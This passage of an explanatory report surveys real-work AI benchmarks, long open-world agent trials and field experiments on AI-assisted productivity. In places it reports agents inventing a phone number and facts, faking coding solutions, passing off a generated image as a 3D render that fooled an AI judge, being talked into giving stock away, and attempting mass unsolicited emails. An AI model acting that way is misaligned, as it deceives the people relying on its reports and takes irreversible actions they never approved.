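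A proof checker also does only part of a mathematician's job. It can confirm that each step follows from the last, but not that the steps are getting closer to a proof, so the models must have had some ability to recognize promising approaches. They did not have to decide what was worth proving, because mathematicians had stated the famous problems precisely and agreed on their importance long before any model attempted them.

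## Tests built from real work and long trials in real settings

Unlike famous mathematical problems, paid work is rarely fully specified. Researchers have tried to make AI tests more like this work in two ways. Some take jobs that professionals have already finished, or requests that people have sent to AI assistants, and have models do them in a standard setting. Others give an agent one long task in the outside world, such as running a shop, and watch what happens.

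### Four samples of real work

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience build the tasks from their own work. Experts then compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected freelance projects and kept 240 for their test. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, for about $41 each. Each project has a client's brief, any files the client supplied and the freelancer's finished work. In one, the client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100.

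In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three human evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version of each project as at least as good as the freelancer's. They agree 94% of the time. The researchers first tried detailed marking schemes, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Berkeley, contains tasks from 55 fields. More than 250 experts submitted past projects that had taken them days or weeks, such as laying out a circuit board. The designers accept only tasks with a checkable result. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. Programs do most of the grading, and an AI judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions about material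 such as video clips.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on everyday errands. Its 100 tasks are based on more than 10 million requests that people had sent to personal AI assistants. Software grouped similar requests, and developers turned common kinds into tasks. Each task begins with a short request and a folder of typically about 188 files, which may include outdated notices and conflicting records. An AI judge grades 90 of the tasks against checklists, and code grades the other ten. An agent that misses one item on the checklist fails the task.

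Even together, benchmarks cover a small part of the economy. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI models, found that only 208 of 923 US occupations had any task covered by at least five benchmark items. Sun and colleagues found that 13 of the 55 fields in their study were not covered by any of 16 major earlier benchmarks.

### How much of the mess survives

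Each of the four tests keeps only some features of ill-structured tasks:

| Test | Ill-structured features that remain | What the designers settled or removed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | No answer key | The assignment is complete, and nobody has to live with the result |
| Remote Labor Index | No answer key | The brief is complete, and there is no contact with the client |
| Agents' Last Exam | Few | An expert's finished version defines success |
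| ShellBench | Conflicting and outdated information | A checklist defines success |

Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved talking to people, such as tutoring, or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions are reasonable for a test that many models have to take under equal conditions, but they remove slow feedback and people who react, two of the features that make a job like rescuing the note-taking app difficult. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark for Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

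The tasks in Agents' Last Exam are realistic but not very ill-structured. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but passed 23.3% of the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that an agent can attempt from the command line. Both benchmarks use automatic checks to decide the result, so the lack of an agreed check can't explain the drop of nearly 60 points. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of another agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attribute these failures to missing professional knowledge, which makes a task harder but no less well defined.

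A strict checklist can also make an agent look worse at judgment than it is. In one ShellBench task, the user wants a restaurant that everyone can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one place as open, but an email shows it is closed for a private party that evening. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because the agent didn't fully follow the user's clear instruction to name the files that supported its choice. In those attempts, the agent had still handled the conflicting records, which were the ill-structured part of the task.

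ShellBench's judge is imperfect too. When people regraded a sample of its decisions without seeing its verdicts, they agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Because failing one item fails the whole task, some of the failed attempts probably deserved to pass. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested and ranked third.

### First and latest scores

Three of the four tests have scores that can be set side by side:

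| Test | First top score | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) |
| ShellBench | 62.5% (November 2026) | 62.5% (December 2026) |

Patwardhan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best models' work on GDPval was approaching the quality of professionals' work and that scores were rising roughly linearly. Those results are hard to compare with current ones because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, people now usually report scores from a version graded by an AI model.

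The rise on the Remote Labor Index is equivalent to going from 6 acceptable projects out of 240 to 38. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in the latest round GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. The testers also improved the working conditions. By July they had raised the computing limit from $30 per project to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and an AI critic that sent work back for revision. No model appears on the leaderboard under both the old and new conditions, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from better models.

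The June scores for Agents' Last Exam covered 152 tasks, but the November scores, listed in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, cover a new list of 122. In September, Snorkel AI listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%. Those percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 152 but not out of 122, so they almost certainly come from the old list. On the new list, the same two models score 43.4% and 42.6%. The old list therefore gives the fairer measure of progress, a rise of about 14 points from June to September.

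ShellBench is too new to show a trend. Its first version covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts, and the December version covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra has the best average at 62.5%, though GPT-6.2 Astra reaches 66.4% at its highest reasoning effort. Consistency is a bigger problem than the averages suggest. GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts 75% of the time but all three only 49% of the time. Across all models, 11% of the attempts that met every correctness requirement failed a safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of an email.

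### A lasting gap or a delay

Low scores on a test built from real work may mean that the test needs an ability models don't gain from their usual training, in which case scores should stay low even as scores on other benchmarks approach the maximum. Models may instead just be slower to improve at this kind of work, and then scores should start low and climb later. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described performance on the Remote Labor Index as near the floor, which seemed to fit a missing ability. Nine months later, scores had risen, and the results looked much more like a delay.

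The estimated length of the delay depends on how one extends the trend. A straight line through 2.5% and 15.8% reaches 50% around mid-2028. An S-shaped curve, on which the odds of success grow by a constant factor, reaches 50% around spring 2027. Two points are too few to determine which is right, and both dates would be too early if larger budgets produced much of the gain.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence that low scores tend to be temporary. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgments of AI work on over 6,000 tasks from the US government's list of occupations. AI performance improved mostly gradually across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few, so AI will probably improve on tasks where it scores low today. But the researchers chose text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so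 the result doesn't extend to work that depends on meeting people or waiting for events.

Rising scores also don't show how models improved. Parsewave, which helped to create ShellBench, uses the same method to build training tasks for leading AI developers. Agents' Last Exam publishes about 150 of its tasks, and anyone can practise on these, although its leaderboards are based on them. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, so it is harder to attribute its rising scores to practice on the test itself, but developers could still have bought similar freelance work and trained on it. How a model improved may not matter to an employer who wants floor plans, because a model trained on a thousand floor plans can draw them, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the score to predict success on a kind of job for which no developer has collected examples.

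On present evidence, "delay" describes only work that somebody can write down as a complete assignment. The scores don't measure the features that all four tests leave out, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is no reason to expect the same rise in running a business.

### Whether models keep their order

Over long stretches of time, newer models nearly always rank above older ones on the Remote Labor Index, as they do on closed tests. Models released close together are much harder to rank. In the results from mid-2026, GPT-5.5 came first among the main agents on Agents' Last Exam at 24.0%, ahead of Fable 5 at 22.0% and Opus 4.8 at 15.8%. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 came first, followed by Opus 4.8 and then GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and the other two ran in Claude Code on both tests, so the choice of agent software doesn't explain the difference. Fable 5's larger budget might explain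 some of it.

More recent models change places too. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a closed test of software tasks, and the scores for ShellBench here use each model's highest effort setting:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 64.3% |

Someone who chose an assistant by its Terminal-Bench score would have picked a model that failed almost half of the everyday errands over one that failed about a third. Scores on the two tests of real work aren't closely correlated either. Across the seven models with scores on both ShellBench and the November list for Agents' Last Exam, the rank correlation is about 0.3 for average ShellBench scores and 0.5 for those at the highest effort. Both are far below the average of 0.79 that Zhu found among twelve benchmarks. But seven models is a tiny sample,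 and all scored between 36% and 46% on Agents' Last Exam, a narrow range that would lower the correlation.

Which model scores higher can also depend on the software used to run it. Koc and colleagues ran nearly all their models in five harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and takes actions. Across all the models, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness, but among the top five models the two mattered about equally. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 65% to 61% in one harness and lost 55% to 63% in another.

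An experiment by the Center for AI Safety separates rank from level very neatly. The testers built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched the human evaluators on four older agents. They then applied it to two new ones:

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it accepted two to three times as much work as they did. One of GPT-5.5's projects helps explain why. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. A person who opens the 3D file sees this at once, but a judge that can't use the design software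 well may look only at the picture. A conversion from automatic scores to human ones can therefore hold for one generation of AI models and fail for the next.

On the METR tasks used to measure time horizons, models do worse as the work takes people longer. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, success stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Models can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could write down quickly. When jobs vary this much, their length is a poor guide to whether an agent can do them.

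### Sending an agent into the world

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a different kind of test, in which researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks in a real setting. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. The researchers judge the result mainly by reading the record of what the agent did.

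Their own project, CRUX, began by having an agent publish an iPhone app. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 and had a computer, an email account and a developer account with Apple. The app was meant to be easy to write. The harder part was supposed to be signing the software, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and getting through a review by people the agent didn't control. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

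People stepped in five times, but four of those were due to Apple's rules or faults in the set-up. The only avoidable intervention came when the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent also invented one instead of asking, and nobody noticed until later. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a way, unprompted, to cut the cost of checking from $35 an hour to $3.

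The trial shows that an agent could complete a long administrative process almost alone. Concerned that this could enable automated spam, Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple a month before publishing. The trial is weaker evidence that agents can deal with people, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections for the agent to answer.

### A shop, a village, a compiler and a browser

Dealing with people was the main difficulty in Project Vend, which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs began in 2025. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for several weeks, ordering stock, setting prices and talking to customers. Kapoor and colleagues report that it made mistakes in prioritising and decision-making, and that customers manipulated it. At one stage it lost nearly all its revenue because it planned poorly, invented facts and gave excessive discounts.

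A later phase with newer models went better, and Anthropic reported a profit every week, but Wall Street Journal journalists talked the agent into giving everything away. Its skill at ordinary trading did not carry over to dealing with people who were trying to trick it. In the third phase, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Luna's job includes hiring human staff and choosing what to sell. This is about as close as any trial has come to a fully ill-structured task, and the results will take a long time to arrive.

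In the AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025, several agents share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity, organising an event or finding subscribers for a newsletter. Agents in 2025 often made things up, misjudged how well they were doing and got stuck in unproductive loops. Agents from late in the year did noticeably better on all three. Some agents also tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, a mistake that can't be undone once the emails are sent.

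Two large software projects had much clearer goals. Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler cost about $20,000 to produce. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and passed a large share of the standard tests. Wilson Lin at the software company Cursor had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents work for a week on a web browser. They wrote more than a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites.

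Both results impressed people who wanted to know whether agents could work productively for days. But people who tried to use the software complained that the compiler failed on a simple "hello world" program and that the browser's welcome page froze. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the public argument arose because neither team had stated in advance what it was measuring. A compiler is one of the most thoroughly specified kinds of program, and an agent can run existing tests for it as often as it likes. The complaints were about whether the software was pleasant to install and easy to maintain, which no such tests measure.

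### Research from question to paper

AI research offers a sharper comparison, because agents have already done well on parts of it that a program can score. In March 2026, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents adjust the training of a small language model, and in two days they cut the time it needed to reach a set standard by 11%. In Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, CRUX tested the rest of the job. They call their method a shadow evaluation:

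1. The researchers find a good paper that its authors have submitted to a conference but not yet made public.
2. An agent receives the paper's central question, without the paper or any hint about promising approaches.
3. The agent has six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further money for experiments and full access to the internet.
4. The paper's authors grade the agent's paper as they would grade a conference submission.

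One question concerned the characters that language models can adopt, and the other concerned how to detect changes in the data a model receives. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both had spent less than half of their $3,000 when they stopped. One agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of a certain kind could work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

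The agents also had plenty of feedback. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding warnings, but never changed the basic design. This qualifies Greenblatt's point about checks that help during the work, because a failing software test usually points to a particular fault, while an objection such as "the data are unconvincing" might require starting again. However, the AI reviewer had only bad papers to judge, so nobody knows whether it could have recognised a good one.

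Before the trial, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Eleven answered a question about engineering, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents didn't get stuck, so even specialists underestimated them on the well-defined part of the job.

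Some earlier AI-written papers did better. One of three that Sakana's AI Scientist submitted to a workshop in 2025 scored high enough to be accepted, and a system called Zochi had a paper accepted at a major conference with some human help. Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons to discount such successes. First, peer review is partly random. When two committees judged the same submissions to a leading conference, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Second, a developer can submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would get at least one accepted 88% of the time.

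Their own design has a different bias, because the authors knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. That could turn a borderline paper into a rejection but is unlikely to account for scores this low. The models tested are also no longer the newest. Repeating one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced nearly all the same failures, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

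### Which missing features caused the failures

The failures in these trials can be sorted by the six features of ill-structured tasks.

| Feature | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Unclear goal | Claudius set poor priorities. The research agents misjudged what would count as a worthwhile result. |
| No agreed check | The research agents treated an honest but weak paper as finished. The compiler passed tests but frustrated users. |
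| Missing context | The app agent invented a phone number. |
| Slow or ambiguous feedback | The app agent spent most of its budget checking for a reply. The research agents gave up on ideas after quick tests. |
| Irreversible mistakes | Agents in the AI Village tried to email hundreds of strangers. |
| Other people who react | Customers and journalists talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. |

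Every feature is matched with at least one failure, which supports the view that each can cause trouble by itself. But matching failures to features takes judgment. Dishonesty could also explain the invented phone number, as could the agent's knowledge that the testers would count its requests for help.

Several failures don't belong in the table. Both research papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which a program could have checked. The app agent lost login details it already had. The restaurant-finders in ShellBench didn't name their sources. These are lapses of memory and attention on clear requirements, and they become more likely as a task gets longer and the instructions are further back. Some of the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and in the real world therefore comes from these lapses, not from vague goals or difficult people.

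In the compiler, the browser, the app and both research projects, the agents programmed well enough to get a working result, as high scores on coding benchmarks would suggest. Those scores didn't predict whether the agent would choose a good question, resist a persuasive customer or ask for a phone number.

### Single runs, human help and selective publication

One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 100%, and two failures in two attempts with any rate up to about 84%. With so few attempts, open-world evaluations are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that they are no use for comparing models when results would vary more between runs than between models. These evaluations are better evidence that something is possible at all. The record of a run also contains information that a pass or fail leaves out,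 such as the fifteen unheeded reviews.

One way to reduce the dependence on one or two questions is to run more trials and have an AI read the results. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) collected agents' attempts at 100 research tasks and had an AI judge write up the faults in each, stage by stage. But the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index was too lenient with the newest models it graded, and an AI that reads research may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote it.

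Human help makes both failures and successes harder to interpret. In the research trial, people repaired a fault in the agent software, gave both agents an extra day and had them rewrite unreadable drafts, so the rejected papers were better than what the agents would have produced alone. In another 2026 experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, coding agents tried to train a language model to work as a general-purpose computer. Two agents failed and faked their solutions when left alone, but one of them succeeded with human guidance. Whether that counts as a success for the AI depends on how much of the thinking the people guiding it did, which is seldom easy to measure.

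Selective publication may distort the picture most. Three of the best-known results come from companies with something to sell. Anthropic ran the compiler project and helped run the shop, and Cursor ran the browser project. The companies have been fairly open about failures, but striking failures, such as the shopkeeping agent giving away its stock, also attract interest. Trials in which an agent does a mediocre job of something ordinary are the least likely to be published, though they may be the most useful to an employer.

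## Field experiments with people who use AI

In field experiments, researchers compare what people achieve with and without a model's help, so the results reflect the person's work as well as the model's. The person usually chooses the task, judges the output and decides what to do with it, so a model can be useful even if it lacks the judgment to do the job alone. A model with excellent benchmark scores can also add little if the person's share of the work is the slow or difficult part.

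### Developers who felt faster but were slower

METR ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the procedure:

1. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, 246 in all, from large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average.
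2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on that task.
4. They did the work and put it through the project's normal review. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
5. They reported the time they had spent, including time on changes that reviewers asked for.

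| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

The developers were fairly good at predicting how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they were wrong about AI's effect on their speed, and using it throughout the trial barely changed their minds. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

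Screen recordings showed that when the developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The last is a form of missing context, one of the six features of ill-structured tasks. The trial had only 16 developers, too few to determine how much each cause contributed.

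An earlier trial with a much weaker AI tool found a large benefit. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that these programmers could see the tests their code had to pass, and that the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. The contrast fits the idea that AI helps most when the whole problem is stated, but the trials also differed in how well the programmers knew the code. A developer with five years on a project is hard to speed up, and everyone in the earlier trial was starting from scratch.

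### A follow-up that some developers avoided

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

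METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take equally long without AI, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight and 90% on the other two. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5%, although the saving on all ten is 22%.

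In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. This is probably right, but the developers' reluctance to work without AI is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the developers in the first trial also believed AI made them faster. Some of them said working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to prefer it even if it saves no time.

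### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company would measure progress by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

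Nobody had assigned the tools at random, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person began using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use increased. The rest of the doubling happened to everyone at once, and AI may or may not have caused it. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods miss gains that grow with use.

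The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Output rose by 44% in repositories that the company had started since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which agrees with METR's result on large, mature projects.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. Maintainers in METR's earlier study rejected a lot of AI-written code that had passed its tests, so lighter review may be letting in unnoticed faults. A steady rate of reversals is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality,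 but it doesn't show whether code that works today will be hard to change in two years.

### How a gain shrinks on the way to a release

A merged pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, through to the release of finished versions. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

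| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level with AI tools (1 = without) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Simple arithmetic can produce a drop of this kind. Suppose a release takes ten weeks, and coding accounts for 40% of that. Doubling the speed of coding saves two weeks, or 20% of the total. The team can now finish a release every eight weeks, which is 25% more releases a year. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the other six weeks would remain, and the gain could not exceed 67%. In general, if a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, output is multiplied by:

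1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With p at 0.4 and s at 2.8, the formula gives 35% more releases, close to the 30% in the data. The match is only suggestive, because nobody measured how these developers divided their time, and 2.8 times as many commits doesn't necessarily mean coding became 2.8 times faster.

The formula also assumes that the other steps take as long as before. At the company He and colleagues studied, changes that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. If review takes two of the ten weeks and now takes 20% longer, the release takes 8.4 weeks instead of eight, and the gain falls from 25% to 19%.

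Demirer and colleagues explain their results with a model in which extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that more of one can't make up for less of the other at all. If code X and human effort H matter equally at some stage and both start at 1, that elasticity gives an output of:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Code has to pass through several stages before release, and some of the gain is lost at each.

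Some of the extra code may also be worth less. Lines of code rose far more than anything else in the table, which could mean that AI writes longer code or that developers now build things they would once have skipped. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they checked, but total use of newly launched apps didn't rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. Faster coding doesn't help developers decide which app people would want, which is the problem facing the owner of the note-taking app.

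### Novices in a laboratory

By mid-2025, leading models were beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from that summer that tested whether such models also helped with practical tasks, using 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the researchers had chosen for their scores on biology benchmarks. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance.

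Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If access to models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

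The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The models probably helped a little, but much less than forecasters expected.

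The goals were clear and instruments measured the results, so vague aims or disputed grading can't explain the gap. The novices lacked context. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and can recognize a bad answer, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that a reply is wrong. The models helped people request their first materials sooner, but those requests were correct about as often as the other group's. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that text describes badly. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, which limits its use in setting laboratories' risk thresholds.

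### An open question against the clock

In a management experiment the task itself was open-ended. Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveling Up or Leveling Down*, had 141 people, almost all students, watch a video about a company and answer a broad question about it in 22 minutes. They then answered a second question, on what the company should consider when motivating teamwork, and this time about half of them could use GPT-4. Two of the researchers marked the answers from 1 to 10. These are the average marks on the second question, as the study's statistical model gives them:

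| Performance on the first question | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weaker | 3.8 | 5.4 |

Weaker performers gained about 1.6 points and stronger ones gained nothing. Strong performers who used the chatbot scored only 0.2 points lower than those who didn't have it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Bergenholtz and colleagues infer from the fall in strong performers' marks between the two questions that the chatbot made them worse. But people who do unusually well on one test tend to do less well on the next, since some of them were lucky the first time.

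The gain for weaker performers is also less certain than it looks. The researchers assigned whole sessions to one condition or the other, and the people who later used GPT-4 had already scored a point higher, on average, on the first question. The statistical model only partly accounts for this.

In interviews, strong performers said they had planned to work with the chatbot but couldn't digest so much text in the time. Many copied its output instead, as did weaker performers. As a result, people who did well on the first question scored hardly any higher on the second than those who did poorly when both groups had GPT-4, compared with almost two points higher when both worked alone. An employer who tests applicants without AI may therefore learn little about how they will rank once everyone has it, at least on work where copying the output is good enough.

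Copying an AI's answer is riskier when somebody has to act on it, because customers respond to what a business does, whereas a marker may reward a fluent essay whoever wrote it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a trial in which a random half of a group of Kenyan entrepreneurs could consult a GPT-4 business adviser over WhatsApp. An abstract of the study on the website of the SIE Workshop, a research seminar, reports no average effect. Entrepreneurs who were already doing well improved by about 20%, and those who were struggling did about 10% worse. The article attributes the difference to whether people could tell good advice from bad, and the abstract adds that the struggling entrepreneurs asked for help with much harder problems.

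### A person and a model together

Unlike a comparison between keen users and everyone else, a randomised trial can show that access to a model caused a difference. But the effect depends on the model, the person and how they work together. The developers in METR's trial were free not to use AI, so a developer who always knew when it would help should never have been slower. The slowdown therefore reflects their misjudgments about when to use AI as well as the quality of the tools.

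How much people gain from AI can depend heavily on their own skill. In a randomised experiment on self-study of a technical subject, Anand and Idan (*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, 2026) found that skill at getting useful answers from a language model and checking them predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People without that skill gained little or did worse. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, in a study of about 160,000 programmers, the least experienced used AI most but the experienced ones got the productivity gains. A model's benchmark score is the same whoever uses the model, so it can't predict both results for the Kenyan entrepreneurs.

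The result of such a trial is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do alone. It may be poor because users failed to bring out an ability the model has, or good because they quietly corrected its mistakes.

Trials are also slow compared with AI progress. Bergenholtz and colleagues collected their data in late 2023 and published in 2026. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent trend suggests, it grows about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI looked at code that people contributed to OpenAI's Codex project up to June 2026. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, although AI models supplied those time estimates.

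METR found that better AI tools also make the comparison group harder to recruit. Among other alternatives, it is considering giving every developer the same fixed task. This would prevent developers from holding back the tasks on which AI helps most, but it would require ready-made assignments, which the 2025 trial avoided by letting developers bring their own work.

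## What the evidence implies for forecasts of dangerous planning ability

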